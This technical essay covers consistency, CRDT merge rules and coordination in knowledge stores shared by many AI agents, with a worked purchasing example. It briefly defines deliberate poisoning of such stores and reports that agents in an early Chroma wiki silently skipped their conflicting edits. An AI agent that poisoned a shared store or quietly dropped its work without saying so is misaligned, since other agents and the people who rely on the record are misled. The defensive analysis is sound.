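# Eventual consistency and poisoning in knowledge stores shared by many AI agents

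## Shared knowledge stores, replicas and eventual consistency

A shared knowledge store is a collection of claims that several AI agents read and write. An agent here means a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tool calls, such as querying a database, editing a file or placing an order. The model works from a context, which is the text of its instructions, its earlier output and the results of its tool calls. Each agent's context is private, so agents need a way to share what they find out, and a common store is one way to do this. Such a store usually has two parts, a knowledge graph and an embedding index. It often also has several copies, and most of the difficulties arise because different agents write to these copies at the same time.

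### Three agents and an approval policy

A knowledge graph stores each claim as a relation between two entities, a subject and an object, and a well-designed store also records the claim's source and date. In a hypothetical company with offices in Lisbon and Toronto, three agents maintain the purchasing records. A finance agent reads the finance handbook, a directory agent reads the staff directory, and a purchasing agent handles orders. Together they have written five claims.

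| Subject | Relation | Object | Writer | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase policy | approval limit | 10,000 euros | finance agent | handbook, 2 March |
| Purchase policy | approver | head of finance | finance agent | handbook, 2 March |
| Head of finance | held by | Marta Reis | directory agent | staff directory, 9 March |
| Order 311 | falls under | purchase policy | purchasing agent | order form, 4 May |
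| Order 311 | amount | 7,000 euros | purchasing agent | order form, 4 May |

None of the three agents recorded whether order 311 needs a signature, but the answer can be found by following the links between their claims. The order falls under the purchase policy, which sets a limit of 10,000 euros. This order is for 7,000, so it can go out unsigned. If the limit were lowered to 5,000, the order would need a signature, and the links would lead to the approver, the head of finance, Marta Reis. So changing one claim alters a conclusion that also rests on other agents' work. Zep, a vendor of agent memory, builds its graphs in much the same way. According to its *Graph overview*, each fact is stored on an edge between two entities, with timestamps for when it became valid or invalid and links to its sources.

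An agent needs a starting point before it can follow links, and a plain-language question does not specify one, so the agent finds it using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, an entity or a relation, so that similar meanings lie close together. The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Does anyone have to sign off this laptop order?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the claim about the approval limit has (0.6, 0.8), and a claim about canteen hours has (0.6, −0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product a · b, which is 0.96 for the question and the approval limit claim, and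 0 for the question and the canteen claim. The embedding index is the searchable collection of these embeddings. In retrieval by similarity, the index returns the claims closest to the question, which then enter the agent's context.

Claims that are close in this sense can still contradict each other. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol for merging the memories of separate agents, gives an example in which a store holds the claim that a firm must retain customer data for seven years. A paraphrase of that claim scores 0.93 against it, while the claim that the firm must delete customer data after two years scores 0.86. A search for the retention rule could easily return both.

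### Why designers keep several copies

Keeping a store on a single machine would be simpler, but designers copy it to several, and the oldest reason is to reduce delay. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018), an overview of the field, notes that large systems replicate data across distant sites for low latency and for availability when machines or links fail. Keeping the replicas in strict agreement would mean consulting a quorum, a sufficiently large group of them, for each operation, which adds at least one network round trip.

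Disconnection and ownership matter as much for agents. Lovén and colleagues describe a multinational whose data-governance agents run in an EU and a US domain. Some devices at the edge of the network are offline for periods and cannot check every claim they receive with a central authority. Each domain has its own retention rules, which must not silently overwrite the other's, and the two may not pool customer records, so they exchange only claims. Agents from different companies may have no common database at all. Cockroach Labs' *A2A Is Now an Open Standard. The Data Layer Underneath It Isn't* (2026) points out that A2A, the protocol through which an agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent, governs the messages but leaves open where the shared state lives, who owns it and what happens when two agents change it at once. Cockroach Labs sells a database to fill that gap, but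 concedes that agents inside one organisation and one framework can mostly rely on their existing database, and that agents which only read face little more than stale data.

Keeping copies of data involves a trade-off. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved that no system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once.

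- Atomic consistency: every operation appears to happen at a single instant on a single machine, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns that write's value or a later one.
- Availability: every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: both properties survive even when the network loses every message between one group of machines and another.

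"Consistency" here concerns the recency and order of reads. It has nothing to do with whether two claims contradict each other.

The proof is short enough to work through using the approval policy as an example. Suppose each office has a replica, a full copy of the store that accepts reads and writes, and the connection between the offices fails on the morning of 4 May.

| Time | Lisbon replica | Toronto replica |
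|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | limit is 10,000; line fails | limit is 10,000; line fails |
| 09:05 | finance agent writes 5,000; replica confirms | limit is 10,000 |
| 09:10 | limit is 5,000 | purchasing agent reads 10,000 and releases order 311 unsigned |
| 09:40 | line returns; replica sends its update | update arrives |
| 09:41 | limit is 5,000 | limit is 5,000 |

At 09:10 the Toronto replica has received no message from Lisbon, so it cannot tell whether anyone has written a change. If nobody had, it would have to answer 10,000. Availability requires it to answer now, without waiting to hear from Lisbon, so it returns 10,000 five minutes after Lisbon confirmed the change. This violates atomic consistency, and a better protocol would not have prevented it.

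A system can have any two of the properties. A designated machine in Lisbon could hold the approval limit and handle every request for it. Toronto would then never get a stale answer, but it could not release orders while the connection was down. On a local network that never partitions, the same arrangement answers every request with the current value. Alternatively, the replicas can keep answering during a partition and sometimes return old values, as web caches do. Gilbert and Lynch also showed that without clocks, a system that always answers cannot limit stale answers to times when the network is losing messages, because a machine cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. If the machine has a timer and messages have a known maximum delay, it can wait that long and only then fall back on its old value.

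The sensible choice probably varies between claims in the same store, because an out-of-date approval limit can allow payments that should have been blocked, while an old canteen timetable does little harm.

### What eventual consistency guarantees

Designers who choose to keep answering usually aim for eventual consistency: if writing stops and updates keep arriving, all replicas end in the same state. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, made this exact. Write cᵢ for the set of updates that replica i has received and sᵢ for its state, and treat two states as equivalent (≡) when every query gives the same answer on both. Eventual consistency then has three conditions, all of them about replicas that have not crashed:

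1. Eventual delivery. An update that has reached one replica eventually reaches every replica.
2. Convergence. If cᵢ and cⱼ are equal and stay equal, then from some later moment on sᵢ ≡ sⱼ.
3. Termination. Every operation finishes.

Strong eventual consistency keeps these conditions but strengthens the second by dropping "from some later moment on", so that sᵢ ≡ sⱼ whenever cᵢ = cⱼ.

Suppose that during the outage the purchasing agent in Toronto had acted on a circulating memo and set the limit to 7,500. By 09:41 each office holds both updates. Under plain eventual consistency, Lisbon may keep returning 5,000 and Toronto 7,500 until some procedure settles the conflict and one of them rolls back. Shapiro and colleagues point out that such a procedure generally needs consensus, a joint decision among the replicas, which is the coordination that eventual consistency is meant to avoid. Strong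 eventual consistency requires both offices to return the same value as soon as they hold the same updates. The rule for combining updates must therefore give the same result in whatever order they arrive. A data structure with such a rule is called a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT.

Strong eventual consistency also suits agents better because it applies at any moment to any two replicas that have received the same updates. The weaker form promises agreement only once writing stops, which never happens in a busy store. Neither form sets a deadline. Gilbert and Lynch sketched a guarantee that does, called Delayed-t consistency. It requires that once the network has delivered everything for longer than a time t, operations that begin afterwards respect all writes completed before that interval.

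Merge rules do not update the copy of a value held in an agent's own context. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, explains that a value returned by a tool call stays in the context unchanged, and the model continues to treat it as current even after someone has changed the original. If the purchasing agent reads the limit once at 09:10 and works through orders until noon, it applies 10,000 all morning, even after both replicas agree on 5,000. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a similar case from travel booking. An agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation, during which the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent books the 14th, even though every component has worked as designed.

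### Convergence, coherence and truth

Replicas have converged when they agree about what the store contains. Claims are coherent when the ones agents use together don't contradict each other. Claims are true when they match the world, in this case the company's actual policy. People easily confuse these properties, partly because "consistent" can mean either converged or coherent, and it also suggests that the claims are true.

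A store can converge without being coherent. Suppose the merge rule keeps every claim it receives. After the outage, both replicas contain the same two claims, "the approval limit is 5,000" and "the approval limit is 7,500", each marked as current. An agent that asks about the limit may get either answer or both. A store can also be incoherent without holding two values for one relation. Shapiro and colleagues define a conflict as a set of concurrent updates that may each be correct alone but that together break some rule. Suppose the policy must always have at least one approver and currently has two. The finance agent removes one because she has left, while the directory agent at the other office removes the other because he has changed jobs. Both removals are justified, but the merged policy has no approver.

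A store can also converge and be coherent while being wrong. Suppose the finance agent misreads the new handbook and replaces the old limit with 50,000. Once the update reaches both offices, the replicas agree and contain no conflicting limit, but large orders go out unsigned. Comparing the replicas would not expose the mistake, because both copies come from the same misreading.

The mathematics of convergence doesn't address truth, so none of this is a defect in it. When one replica adds an item and another removes it at the same time, Shapiro and colleagues list several rules that all converge: the addition wins, the removal wins, or the replica with the highest IP address wins. The last rule converges even though an IP address has no bearing on the content in dispute, such as a purchasing policy. Lovén and colleagues say plainly that their protocol makes replicas agree on which claims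 are active and which an authority has overruled, but doesn't ensure that the overruling is correct. Two contradictory claims can both remain active, joined by a link that records the contradiction, until someone with the authority to do so decides between them.

If every claim in a store is true, the store is also coherent, because true claims can't contradict each other. But a coherent store can still contain false claims. Whether two claims contradict each other also depends on their dates and scope. "10,000 until 4 May" and "5,000 from 4 May" are compatible, but would contradict each other without the dates. An auditor who asks about April needs the older claim.

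### Crashes, lies and honest mistakes

Guarantees of convergence depend on assumptions about how participants can fail. Shapiro and colleagues allow machines to crash without warning and either stay down or recover with their memory intact, and they allow the network to split and heal. These faults are benign, meaning that a participant may act late or do less than it should, but never sends anything false about its own state. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds even if all replicas but one crash simultaneously.

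A Byzantine participant is a writer or replica that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different peers different things. A single one can prevent replicas from converging, even in a system that would converge despite many crashes. Suppose a replica sends Lisbon an update labelled 88 with a limit of 5,000, and sends Toronto an update with the same label but a limit of 50,000. If the replicas compare only labels, the two offices will appear to have received the same updates, but their states will differ. Shapiro and colleagues assume that no participant is Byzantine, as do Lovén and colleagues. Some replication methods tolerate Byzantine participants, but they need other mechanisms.

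Poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of claims or embeddings to cause errors by agents that use the store. An agent that misreads a handbook, by contrast, makes an honest error. The literature does not always make this distinction. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) lists seven kinds of fault for replicated agents and separates stale evidence from "hallucinated premises", which are propositions that a model generates with no support in the record. However, its category of poisoned beliefs covers any incorrect or unvalidated belief that one replica accepts and passes to others, whether or not anyone meant harm.

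Their usage has some merit, since a limit of 50,000 does the same damage whoever wrote it, and the entry in the graph may look identical. But the distinction between honest errors and attacks matters for defence, because attackers, unlike people making honest mistakes, pick the claim that benefits them most and can adjust it to get past whatever check is in place. Poisoning and Byzantine behaviour are also not the same thing. A poisoner may follow the replication protocol exactly and send every peer the same well-formed lie, and a Byzantine replica may just have faulty hardware.

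### What current products promise

Many shared memories on the market are single services that many agents connect to, rather than stores replicated among agents in the sense above. Their documented consistency guarantees are correspondingly stronger, though still limited.

Letta, whose software manages memory for agents, offers blocks of text that several agents can share. Letta's *Shared memory* states that when one agent updates a block, the others see the change immediately. It rates appending text as safe when several agents write at once, and a targeted edit as mostly safe because the edit fails if the passage has changed in the meantime. It rates a full rewrite as unsafe because the last rewrite replaces any earlier one. The documentation advises making one agent the owner for heavy edits, and describes a read-only setting for content that should stay constant, such as policies. An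 agent may therefore see the current text immediately, but that text may lack another agent's correction because a later rewrite removed it.

Neo4j, which makes a widely used graph database, is more cautious in *Cross-agent memory sharing*. Each agent connects to a common graph and keeps no private copy of it. Even so, Neo4j warns that agents may not have the same context at the same time, since they may query different parts of the graph, cache results, or read before background processing has finished. Its tools for detecting duplicate entities also do not guarantee that every simultaneous write is merged correctly. Background processing is common elsewhere too. AWS's *Memory types*, for example, describes a separate process that extracts long-term memory from conversations after the service has stored them. Until that process finishes, the store contains the raw statement but not the claim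 drawn from it.

Embedding indexes can also lag. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* says that its vector database is eventually consistent and that new data may take a moment to show up in queries. Developers can check for this lag by comparing sequence numbers. Each write to a given section of a serverless index gets a number, and each query response carries the number of the latest write it reflects. A response carrying number 5 therefore reflects write 4, though write 5 may have altered or deleted the same record.

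Using a single database does not by itself prevent conflicts. In an example from Cockroach Labs, two agents check whether a compliance task is free, find that it is, and both claim it. The result depends on the database's isolation setting, which controls how far simultaneous transactions may interfere. Under a permissive setting, both claims succeed and the second silently replaces the first. Under the strictest setting, the database aborts the second claim, and that agent has to read again. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents' shared state, reports silent overwrites in all 20 trials when four agents wrote to the same key under a last-writer-wins rule. This small benchmark was built to provoke the problem, so it shows that nothing in such a store prevents the loss, but not how often the loss happens in ordinary use. The paper also states that production memory systems, including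 Letta and Zep, assume one writer for each item.

Aborting and retrying wastes little work in an ordinary database, but for an agent it can throw away minutes of paid reasoning. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how the database company Chroma ran into this problem while building a wiki that a swarm of agents writes together. An early version resolved conflicts with git, the version-control tool, and agents responded to conflicts by silently skipping their edits. In the present design, each agent locks a page when it first reads it. If an older job needs the page, the younger one stops but keeps whatever it has already written. Escriva argues that this is not eventual consistency, because the pages share a single ordered history. However, Chroma gave up the guarantee that a set of related edits appears all together or not at all.

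### Consistency without an agreed definition

Hardware designers call this kind of contract between writers and readers a memory consistency model. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, a position paper from March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues argue that agents need one. They distinguish shared memory, where all agents use one pool, from distributed memory, where each agent has its own and synchronises selectively, and they place most real systems in between. They also divide memory into layers: input and output, a small, fast cache for immediate reasoning, and a large, slow store that includes vector and graph databases. They argue that two protocols are missing, one for agents to reuse each other's cached results and one to settle who may read or write what, and in what units.

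They regard consistency as the most pressing gap and divide it into two problems. The first, familiar from hardware, is when an agent's write becomes visible to others and in what order concurrent writes appear. The second is what an agent should do when it reads records that are stale or in conflict. They argue that both are harder than in hardware because the items differ in kind (evidence, plans, traces of tool use), agents rarely declare which items depend on which, and a conflict often lies in what two records mean. They conclude that multi-agent memory consistency "has not been formally defined" and that no framework exists to detect or classify violations in practice.

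Taken literally, that statement was already too strong about visibility, since the definitions of Shapiro and colleagues apply to a replicated graph of claims just as they do to a shopping cart. It is much more accurate about reading. Work published within months has narrowed the gap in several ways. Khan specified four concurrency anomalies in a formal language and gave machine-checked proofs that particular designs prevent them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) credits this as the first formal consistency hierarchy for multi-agent systems. Khan's model assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, which is seldom true of deployed systems. Its four main anomalies concern a single store, and Khan separately treats the one that requires replicas, in which agents see different versions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is more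 practical and names four failures to test for in a running service: leakage to unauthorised readers, stale information that keeps spreading, contradictions that persist, and loss of the record of where a claim came from.

He and Yu question whether identical replicas are the right goal for agents. Two agents may summarise the same evidence in different words and still act alike, so He and Yu require identical copies only of the evidence log. The beliefs drawn from the log must stay within a set distance of each other in meaning. The guarantee therefore depends on how that distance is measured, and one measure they propose is a threshold on embedding similarity. Based on the scores in the retention example, a threshold loose enough to accept some paraphrases could also accept a contradiction.

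## How copies of a knowledge graph converge

Strong eventual consistency requires a merge rule that gives the same result regardless of the order in which updates arrive. For a graph of claims, the simplest such rule is set union. Most practical designs start from union and add a way for agents to delete and correct claims.

### A set that only grows

Treat the store as a set of triples (subject, relation, object) that agents can add to but never remove from. An update is a small set of new triples, and a replica merges it by taking the union with what it already holds. Convergence follows from three properties of union:

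- Commutativity, A ∪ B = B ∪ A, covers updates that arrive in different orders.
- Associativity, (A ∪ B) ∪ C = A ∪ (B ∪ C), covers updates that travel in batches, for instance when a third office forwards everything it has collected.
- Idempotence, A ∪ A = A, covers messages that the network delivers twice.

Suppose the Lisbon and Toronto replicas start from the same state S and have both received the updates u₁, …, uₙ. Each replica merges the updates into S by union, but the two may differ in the order, grouping and repetition of the updates. These differences don't affect the result, because union is commutative, associative and idempotent. Both states therefore equal S ∪ u₁ ∪ … ∪ uₙ. The replicas are identical as soon as they hold the same updates, and they don't need to coordinate before writing.

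Some plausible merge rules have two of these properties and fail for lack of the third.

| Merge rule for two values | Missing property | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | idempotence | a repeated message counts a 7,000 euro order twice |
| Average them | associativity | 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 give 8,125 or 6,875, depending on which two meet first |
| Keep the one that arrived last | commutativity | replicas that receive two values in opposite orders keep different ones |

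Taking the larger of two numbers has all three properties, so it converges. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the general pattern. The states of a CRDT form a lattice, an ordered collection in which any two states have a smallest state at or above both. Merging moves a replica up to that state, and no operation moves it back down. For sets, the order is inclusion, and merging two sets produces their union.

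In a store of claims, each element of the set should include the claim's source and date. Otherwise, "order 311, amount, 7,000 euros" from the order form and the same triple from an invoice become one element, and the store no longer records that two documents gave the same amount.

### Deleting a claim

Ordinary deletion doesn't commute with addition. If Lisbon receives "add t" and then "delete t", the triple t is gone. If Toronto receives the deletion first, it has nothing to delete, and t stays when the addition arrives later. A common remedy, which Hellerstein and Alvaro describe and Amazon used for its shopping cart, is to record deletions in a second set that also only grows. A triple is present if it is in the set of additions and not in the set of deletions. Both sets converge, so the result does too. But nothing leaves the set of deletions, so a deleted triple can't come back, which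 is awkward when a supplier loses its approval in March and regains it in June.

The observed-remove set solves this by giving every addition its own identity. *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* (2012) specifies that adding t creates a new hidden token n and stores the pair (t, n). Removing t marks as deleted only the pairs that the removing replica holds at that moment. If an agent adds t again in June, the new pair has a new token, which the removal in March did not cover. The survey *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) calls the general idea observed-cancel, meaning that an operation cancels the earlier operations visible to it, as if nobody had issued them.

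The store still needs a way to choose between conflicting concurrent writes. Suppose both offices hold "Norvik is an approved supplier" when the connection between them fails. At 10:02 the finance agent in Lisbon removes the triple because Norvik has failed a credit check. At 10:05 the purchasing agent in Toronto adds it again after reading a renewed contract. Neither agent knows about the other's write.

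| Merge rule | Norvik after the merge | Update lost |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-remove set | approved | the finance agent's removal |
| Remove-wins set | not approved | the purchasing agent's addition |
| Last writer wins, by timestamp | approved | the removal, because 10:05 is later |

In the observed-remove set, the removal applies only to the old token, so the new pair survives. *Remove-Win* (2019) describes the opposite design. Each removal has a tag, and each replica keeps a history of the tags it has received. If that history contains a removal the adding agent had not seen, the removal cancels the addition. This is probably the safer choice for a list of approved suppliers, because keeping Norvik by mistake could cost money, while dropping it by mistake causes a delay.

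Last writer wins keeps the write with the highest timestamp. Taking the maximum makes the copies converge, but the outcome depends on the clocks. If Toronto's clock were five minutes slow, its addition would carry the time 10:00 and the removal would win. The rule also discards more than the other two. When designers apply it to a whole relation and two agents write different values, it discards one of them, whereas an observed-remove set keeps both because they are different triples. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard example, in which two simultaneous withdrawals from an account may leave a balance that reflects only one.

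Deletion markers take up space, but a replica can't safely discard one while an old copy of the addition may still arrive. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that reclaiming the space eventually requires all machines to agree, although they can do this in the background without delaying writes.

### Replicated RDF graphs

RDF, the standard data format for linked data on the web, represents a graph as a set of triples, so these constructions carry over almost directly. *Co-evolution of RDF Datasets* (2016) describes an early attempt, C-Set, which made concurrent operations on a semantic store commute. *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* notes that C-Set has an anomaly that the observed-remove set avoids. In *Synchronizing Semantic Stores with Commutative Replicated Data Types*, Ibáñez, Skaf-Molli and colleagues later adapted the observed-remove set to SPARQL Update, the language for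 changing RDF data, and called the result SU-Set. NextGraph's *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types (CRDT)* states that its graph type, which links data across documents, follows SU-Set.

A SPARQL deletion can name a pattern, such as every triple about Norvik. Under observed-remove logic, it removes only the matching triples that the replica holds when the deletion runs. If Lisbon runs the deletion before receiving a new address for Norvik that Toronto has just added, the address survives the merge, and the graph contains nothing else about that supplier.

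Graphs that store entities as separate records can also end up with links to entities that no longer exist, because one agent may delete an entity while another adds a link to it. *A Datalog Framework for Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (2026) specifies replicated graphs in a logic language and proves that its constructions never leave these dangling links. One construction removes an entity by removing every link visible at that moment.

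These designs have not yet produced a standard. The web standards body W3C hosted the *CRDT for RDF Community Group*, which lists seven existing efforts, including SU-Set. According to W3C, the group's founders proposed it in October 2024 as a neutral forum for coordinating such work and writing specifications.

### How MELD replicates the status of a claim

An agent that uses a shared store needs to know whether a claim still stands as well as whether it is present. MELD, the merging protocol from the previous section, therefore replicates a status for each claim. The possible statuses form a chain:

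active < deprecated < overruled < revoked

Lovén and colleagues build the mechanism from a grow-only set.

1. To change a status, an agent publishes a status link, a small record that identifies the claim and the new status. It never edits an earlier record. MELD's automatic merging can only mark claims active or deprecated, and the two higher statuses require a link from an authority.
2. Each replica adds every status link it receives to a set. Replicas merge these sets by union.
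3. When an agent reads a claim, the replica takes the links that pass a check on authorisation and staleness and returns the highest status among them.

In the example about customer data, one replica has deprecated the claim that the firm must delete records after two years, and the EU authority has overruled that claim. Machines may receive these two links in either order, but once a machine has both, the maximum is "overruled". An "active" link that arrives later doesn't revive the claim, because it can't raise the maximum. In a simulation with four contested claims, Lovén and colleagues applied the same links in 200 random orders and always obtained the same statuses. When they let the last link to arrive determine the status, they obtained 24 different outcomes.

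Convergence depends on every replica eventually receiving every link. MELD can limit updates to the replicas likely to need them, but this routing sometimes misses a replica that does. Replicas therefore compare digests at intervals, a technique called anti-entropy. For each claim, a digest contains a sorted list of the identifiers of its status links and a hash of that list. Two replicas with the same links produce identical digests, so any difference reveals a missing link. Each replica then fetches the links it lacks, and fetching a link twice does no harm because union is idempotent.

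Lovén and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated replicas, 24 claims and 168 links, dropping deliveries at random. When they dropped one in ten, agreement fell to 0.117, where 1 means all replicas hold the same statuses. At worst, all 12 differed. One round of digests, about 34 kilobytes, restored full agreement. Digests can't recover a link that every replica has lost. Recovering it requires a separate log of past messages, which a machine can reread when it reconnects.

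#### Why the check runs at reading

If a replica checks each link on arrival and discards those that fail, the result of the check may depend on what the replica already holds. Suppose replicas reject status links for claims that are no longer active, and two links for the same claim are in transit.

| | Arrives first | Arrives second | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica A | overrule: accepted | revoke: refused | overruled |
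| Replica B | revoke: accepted | overrule: refused | revoked |

Both replicas have received the same links, but they will disagree permanently because each has discarded the link that would resolve the disagreement. Lovén and colleagues ran a similar race in 200 random orders. The outcomes split 101 to 99 when the check was at admission, but every order ended in "revoked" when the check was at reading, because each replica applied the same rule to the same complete set of links.

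MELD also checks authorisation at read time. A link counts only if its author belongs to the claim's scope, such as the EU domain, and has enough authority there. If a US agent tries to overrule an EU claim, its link stays in the set, where auditors can see it, but has no effect on the claim's status. MELD's check looks only at fields fixed when the link was written, so it gives the same answer on every replica and would converge even at admission. But a company that changes who has authority would soon want to consult a current list of office holders, and replicas would receive changes to that list at different times. If the check ran at admission, a link refused under the old list would be gone when the new one arrived. When replicas compared digests, one that had discarded a link would also appear to lack it, and would fetch and discard it again in every round.

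#### The partition test

To test recovery from a partition, Lovén and colleagues ran three replicas on separate machines in the University of Oulu's 5G test network. In each of 30 trials, they separated one replica from the other two and gave each side a different status link for the same claim. They then delivered both links to every replica in random order. The replicas returned to a single status in all 30 trials with MELD's status layer and in 11 with last-writer-wins.

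The algebra predicts all 30 successes, so the trials mainly test whether the code implements it correctly. The comparison is less informative than it looks because "last writer" here meant the last link to arrive, a rule that isn't commutative. If each of three replicas receives two links in random order, all three end on the same link by chance a quarter of the time, or in seven or eight trials out of 30. A last-writer rule with fixed timestamps would also have reconverged every time, though it could have let a later "deprecated" override an earlier "overruled".

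The researchers created the partition by withholding the links rather than by cutting the network. In a separate test over real long-distance connections, they disconnected one of three sites and then restored it. The copies reconverged in all ten trials, with a median delay of about three seconds. Most of that time was spent reconnecting and catching up on missed messages.

Both tests assume benign faults, meaning that no replica misreports its authority or sends different links to different peers. The guarantee also covers only the statuses. The links that record how claims relate depend on each replica's own merge decisions, which can vary with the order of arrival.

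### Identical replicas that break a rule

Some relations allow only one value. A company has one head of finance, and in the purchasing graph that post determines who can approve a large order. Suppose Marta Reis, the head of finance, leaves while the connection between the offices is down. The directory agent in Lisbon reads an appointment notice naming Inês Duarte, while another agent in Toronto reads a memo naming Paul Tremblay. Both replicas use an observed-remove set, and the tokens appear in brackets.

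| | Lisbon: head of finance held by | Toronto: head of finance held by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | Marta Reis (a1) | Marta Reis (a1) |
| During the outage | Inês Duarte (b1), a1 removed | Paul Tremblay (c1), a1 removed |
| After the merge | Inês Duarte (b1), Paul Tremblay (c1) | Inês Duarte (b1), Paul Tremblay (c1) |

Each agent could have checked the rule before writing and would have found it satisfied. The merge also worked correctly. It applied both removals, kept both additions and left the replicas identical. Yet both replicas now list two people for a post that allows one. Exchanging digests won't reveal the fault because the replicas match, so the store has to check the rule against the merged contents.

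Last-writer-wins would keep only the name with the latest timestamp. If the agent in Toronto wrote last but relied on a week-old memo, the store would discard the correct appointment and show no sign of conflict.

### Which rules survive merging

Bailis and colleagues worked out exactly when this can happen. They call a rule about a database's contents an invariant. I(D) means that state D satisfies the invariant, and D₁ ⊔ D₂ is the merge of two states. In the example, I(D₁) and I(D₂) both hold, but I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) does not.

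A set of operations is invariant confluent if merging two valid states always produces another valid state, where a valid state is one that satisfies the invariant. This must hold for any two states that replicas can reach from a common starting point by writing and merging, with the invariant intact at every step. Bailis and colleagues proved that replicas can preserve the invariant, answer every request and converge without coordinating during a write if and only if the operations meet this condition.

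Sufficiency is easier to prove, because if valid states always merge into valid states, each replica can check its own writes and accept whatever arrives. Proving necessity takes the same kind of partition argument as Gilbert and Lynch's proof. Lisbon must accept its appointment if Toronto has made none. During a partition it can't tell whether Toronto has, so it must accept in either case. Toronto must do the same, and if both have made appointments, the rule breaks when the replicas converge. To avoid that, at least one office must wait or refuse, or the replicas must stay different.

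The answer depends on the rule and the operation together. The examples below restate results from Bailis and colleagues in terms of a store of claims.

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim names a source | any | yes |
| No two entities share an identifier | an agent chooses a particular identifier | no |
| No two entities share an identifier | a replica assigns one from its own range | yes |
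| Every link leads to an existing entity | adding entities and links | yes |
| Every link leads to an existing entity | deleting an entity alone | no |
| Every link leads to an existing entity | deleting an entity and all its links | yes |
| Total spending stays below a limit | increasing the total | no |
| Total spending stays below a limit | reducing the total | yes |
| A policy has exactly two approvers | adding or removing approvers | no |

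A rule that applies to each claim separately, such as requiring a source, still holds after a merge by union, because union adds no claims that weren't already in one of the replicas. Rules that count claims or compare them with one another often fail, because each replica holds only part of the data needed to check them. For example, two replicas can each add a different head of finance, just as they can assign the same identifier to different entities. A small change to the operation can sometimes prevent the conflict. Giving each replica its own range of numbers for new entities prevents duplicate identifiers, but the candidates for head of finance can't be divided up that way.

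Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination. The other two concerned consecutive order numbers. Their prototype gave each order a temporary identifier and assigned the real number at the last step on a single server. It processed over 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result.

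Agents rarely need that kind of speed. Coordinating a write between Virginia and Oregon took 83 milliseconds in measurements that Bailis and colleagues cite, which is little compared with the seconds that a language model may spend on one step. Outages are harder for agents to cope with, because coordinated writes stop altogether. The remedy for both delays and outages is to coordinate only where a rule requires it. The company could let only the Lisbon office change the head of finance and the approval limit, while both offices continue to add orders, suppliers and sources.

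Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only the invariants that someone has written down. In a graph that agents build from documents, quite possibly nobody has declared how many people may hold a post, in which case a merged state with two heads of finance counts as valid.

### Which conclusions survive new information

Agents also draw conclusions from what a replica holds at the time. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", identifies which conclusions are safe to draw before all the input has arrived. Hellerstein and Alvaro call a program P monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T, so more input can add to the output but never retract any of it. The theorem states that a program can run consistently across several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is consistent in this sense if its final output is the same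 whatever order the input arrives in.

Two searches on a graph spread over several machines show when a machine can act without hearing from the others. In deadlock detection, an edge means that one transaction is waiting for another, and a cycle means that none of the transactions in it can proceed. A machine that finds a cycle can report it at once, because further edges can't make it disappear. In garbage collection, an edge means that one object refers to another, and a machine may delete an object only if no path leads to it from the program's root. A machine that finds no path can't be sure that none exists, because the missing edge may be on a machine it hasn't heard from.

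The purchasing agent asks both kinds of question. "Is there a policy that covers order 311?" is about whether a path exists, and in a store that only grows, a path once found remains. "Is there no rule that requires a signature?" is about an absence. In the previous section, the Toronto replica answered that second question while a failed line kept Lisbon's lower limit from reaching it, and the order went out unsigned.

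One direction of the proof is straightforward. If output only accumulates, every replica that receives all the input ends with the same output. The converse has to rule out every scheme for avoiding coordination, and it depends on what counts as coordination. Ameloot and colleagues, whose proof Hellerstein and Alvaro summarise, distinguish coordination from ordinary data movement by supposing that all the data is already on one machine. A deadlock detector then needs no messages, but a garbage collector still does, because it can't establish that its data is complete until the other machines confirm that they have nothing to add.

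*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) disputes part of this account. It argues that the absence of coordination already implies independence from input order, so order independence can't also define consistency. The paper proves a more general version of the theorem that defines monotonicity for any ordered collection and still separates monotonic from non-monotonic problems.

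The theorem also explains why a CRDT can converge without making every read from it safe. The observed-remove set stores additions and deletion markers, and both collections only grow. To list the current triples, though, a replica subtracts the deleted ones from the additions, and this isn't monotonic because a new marker shortens the list. MELD's statuses behave similarly. If the set of authorised links only grows, a claim's status can only rise, so an agent can safely conclude that a claim has been overruled or revoked. But the agent usually needs to check whether the claim is active, and a status of "active" may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

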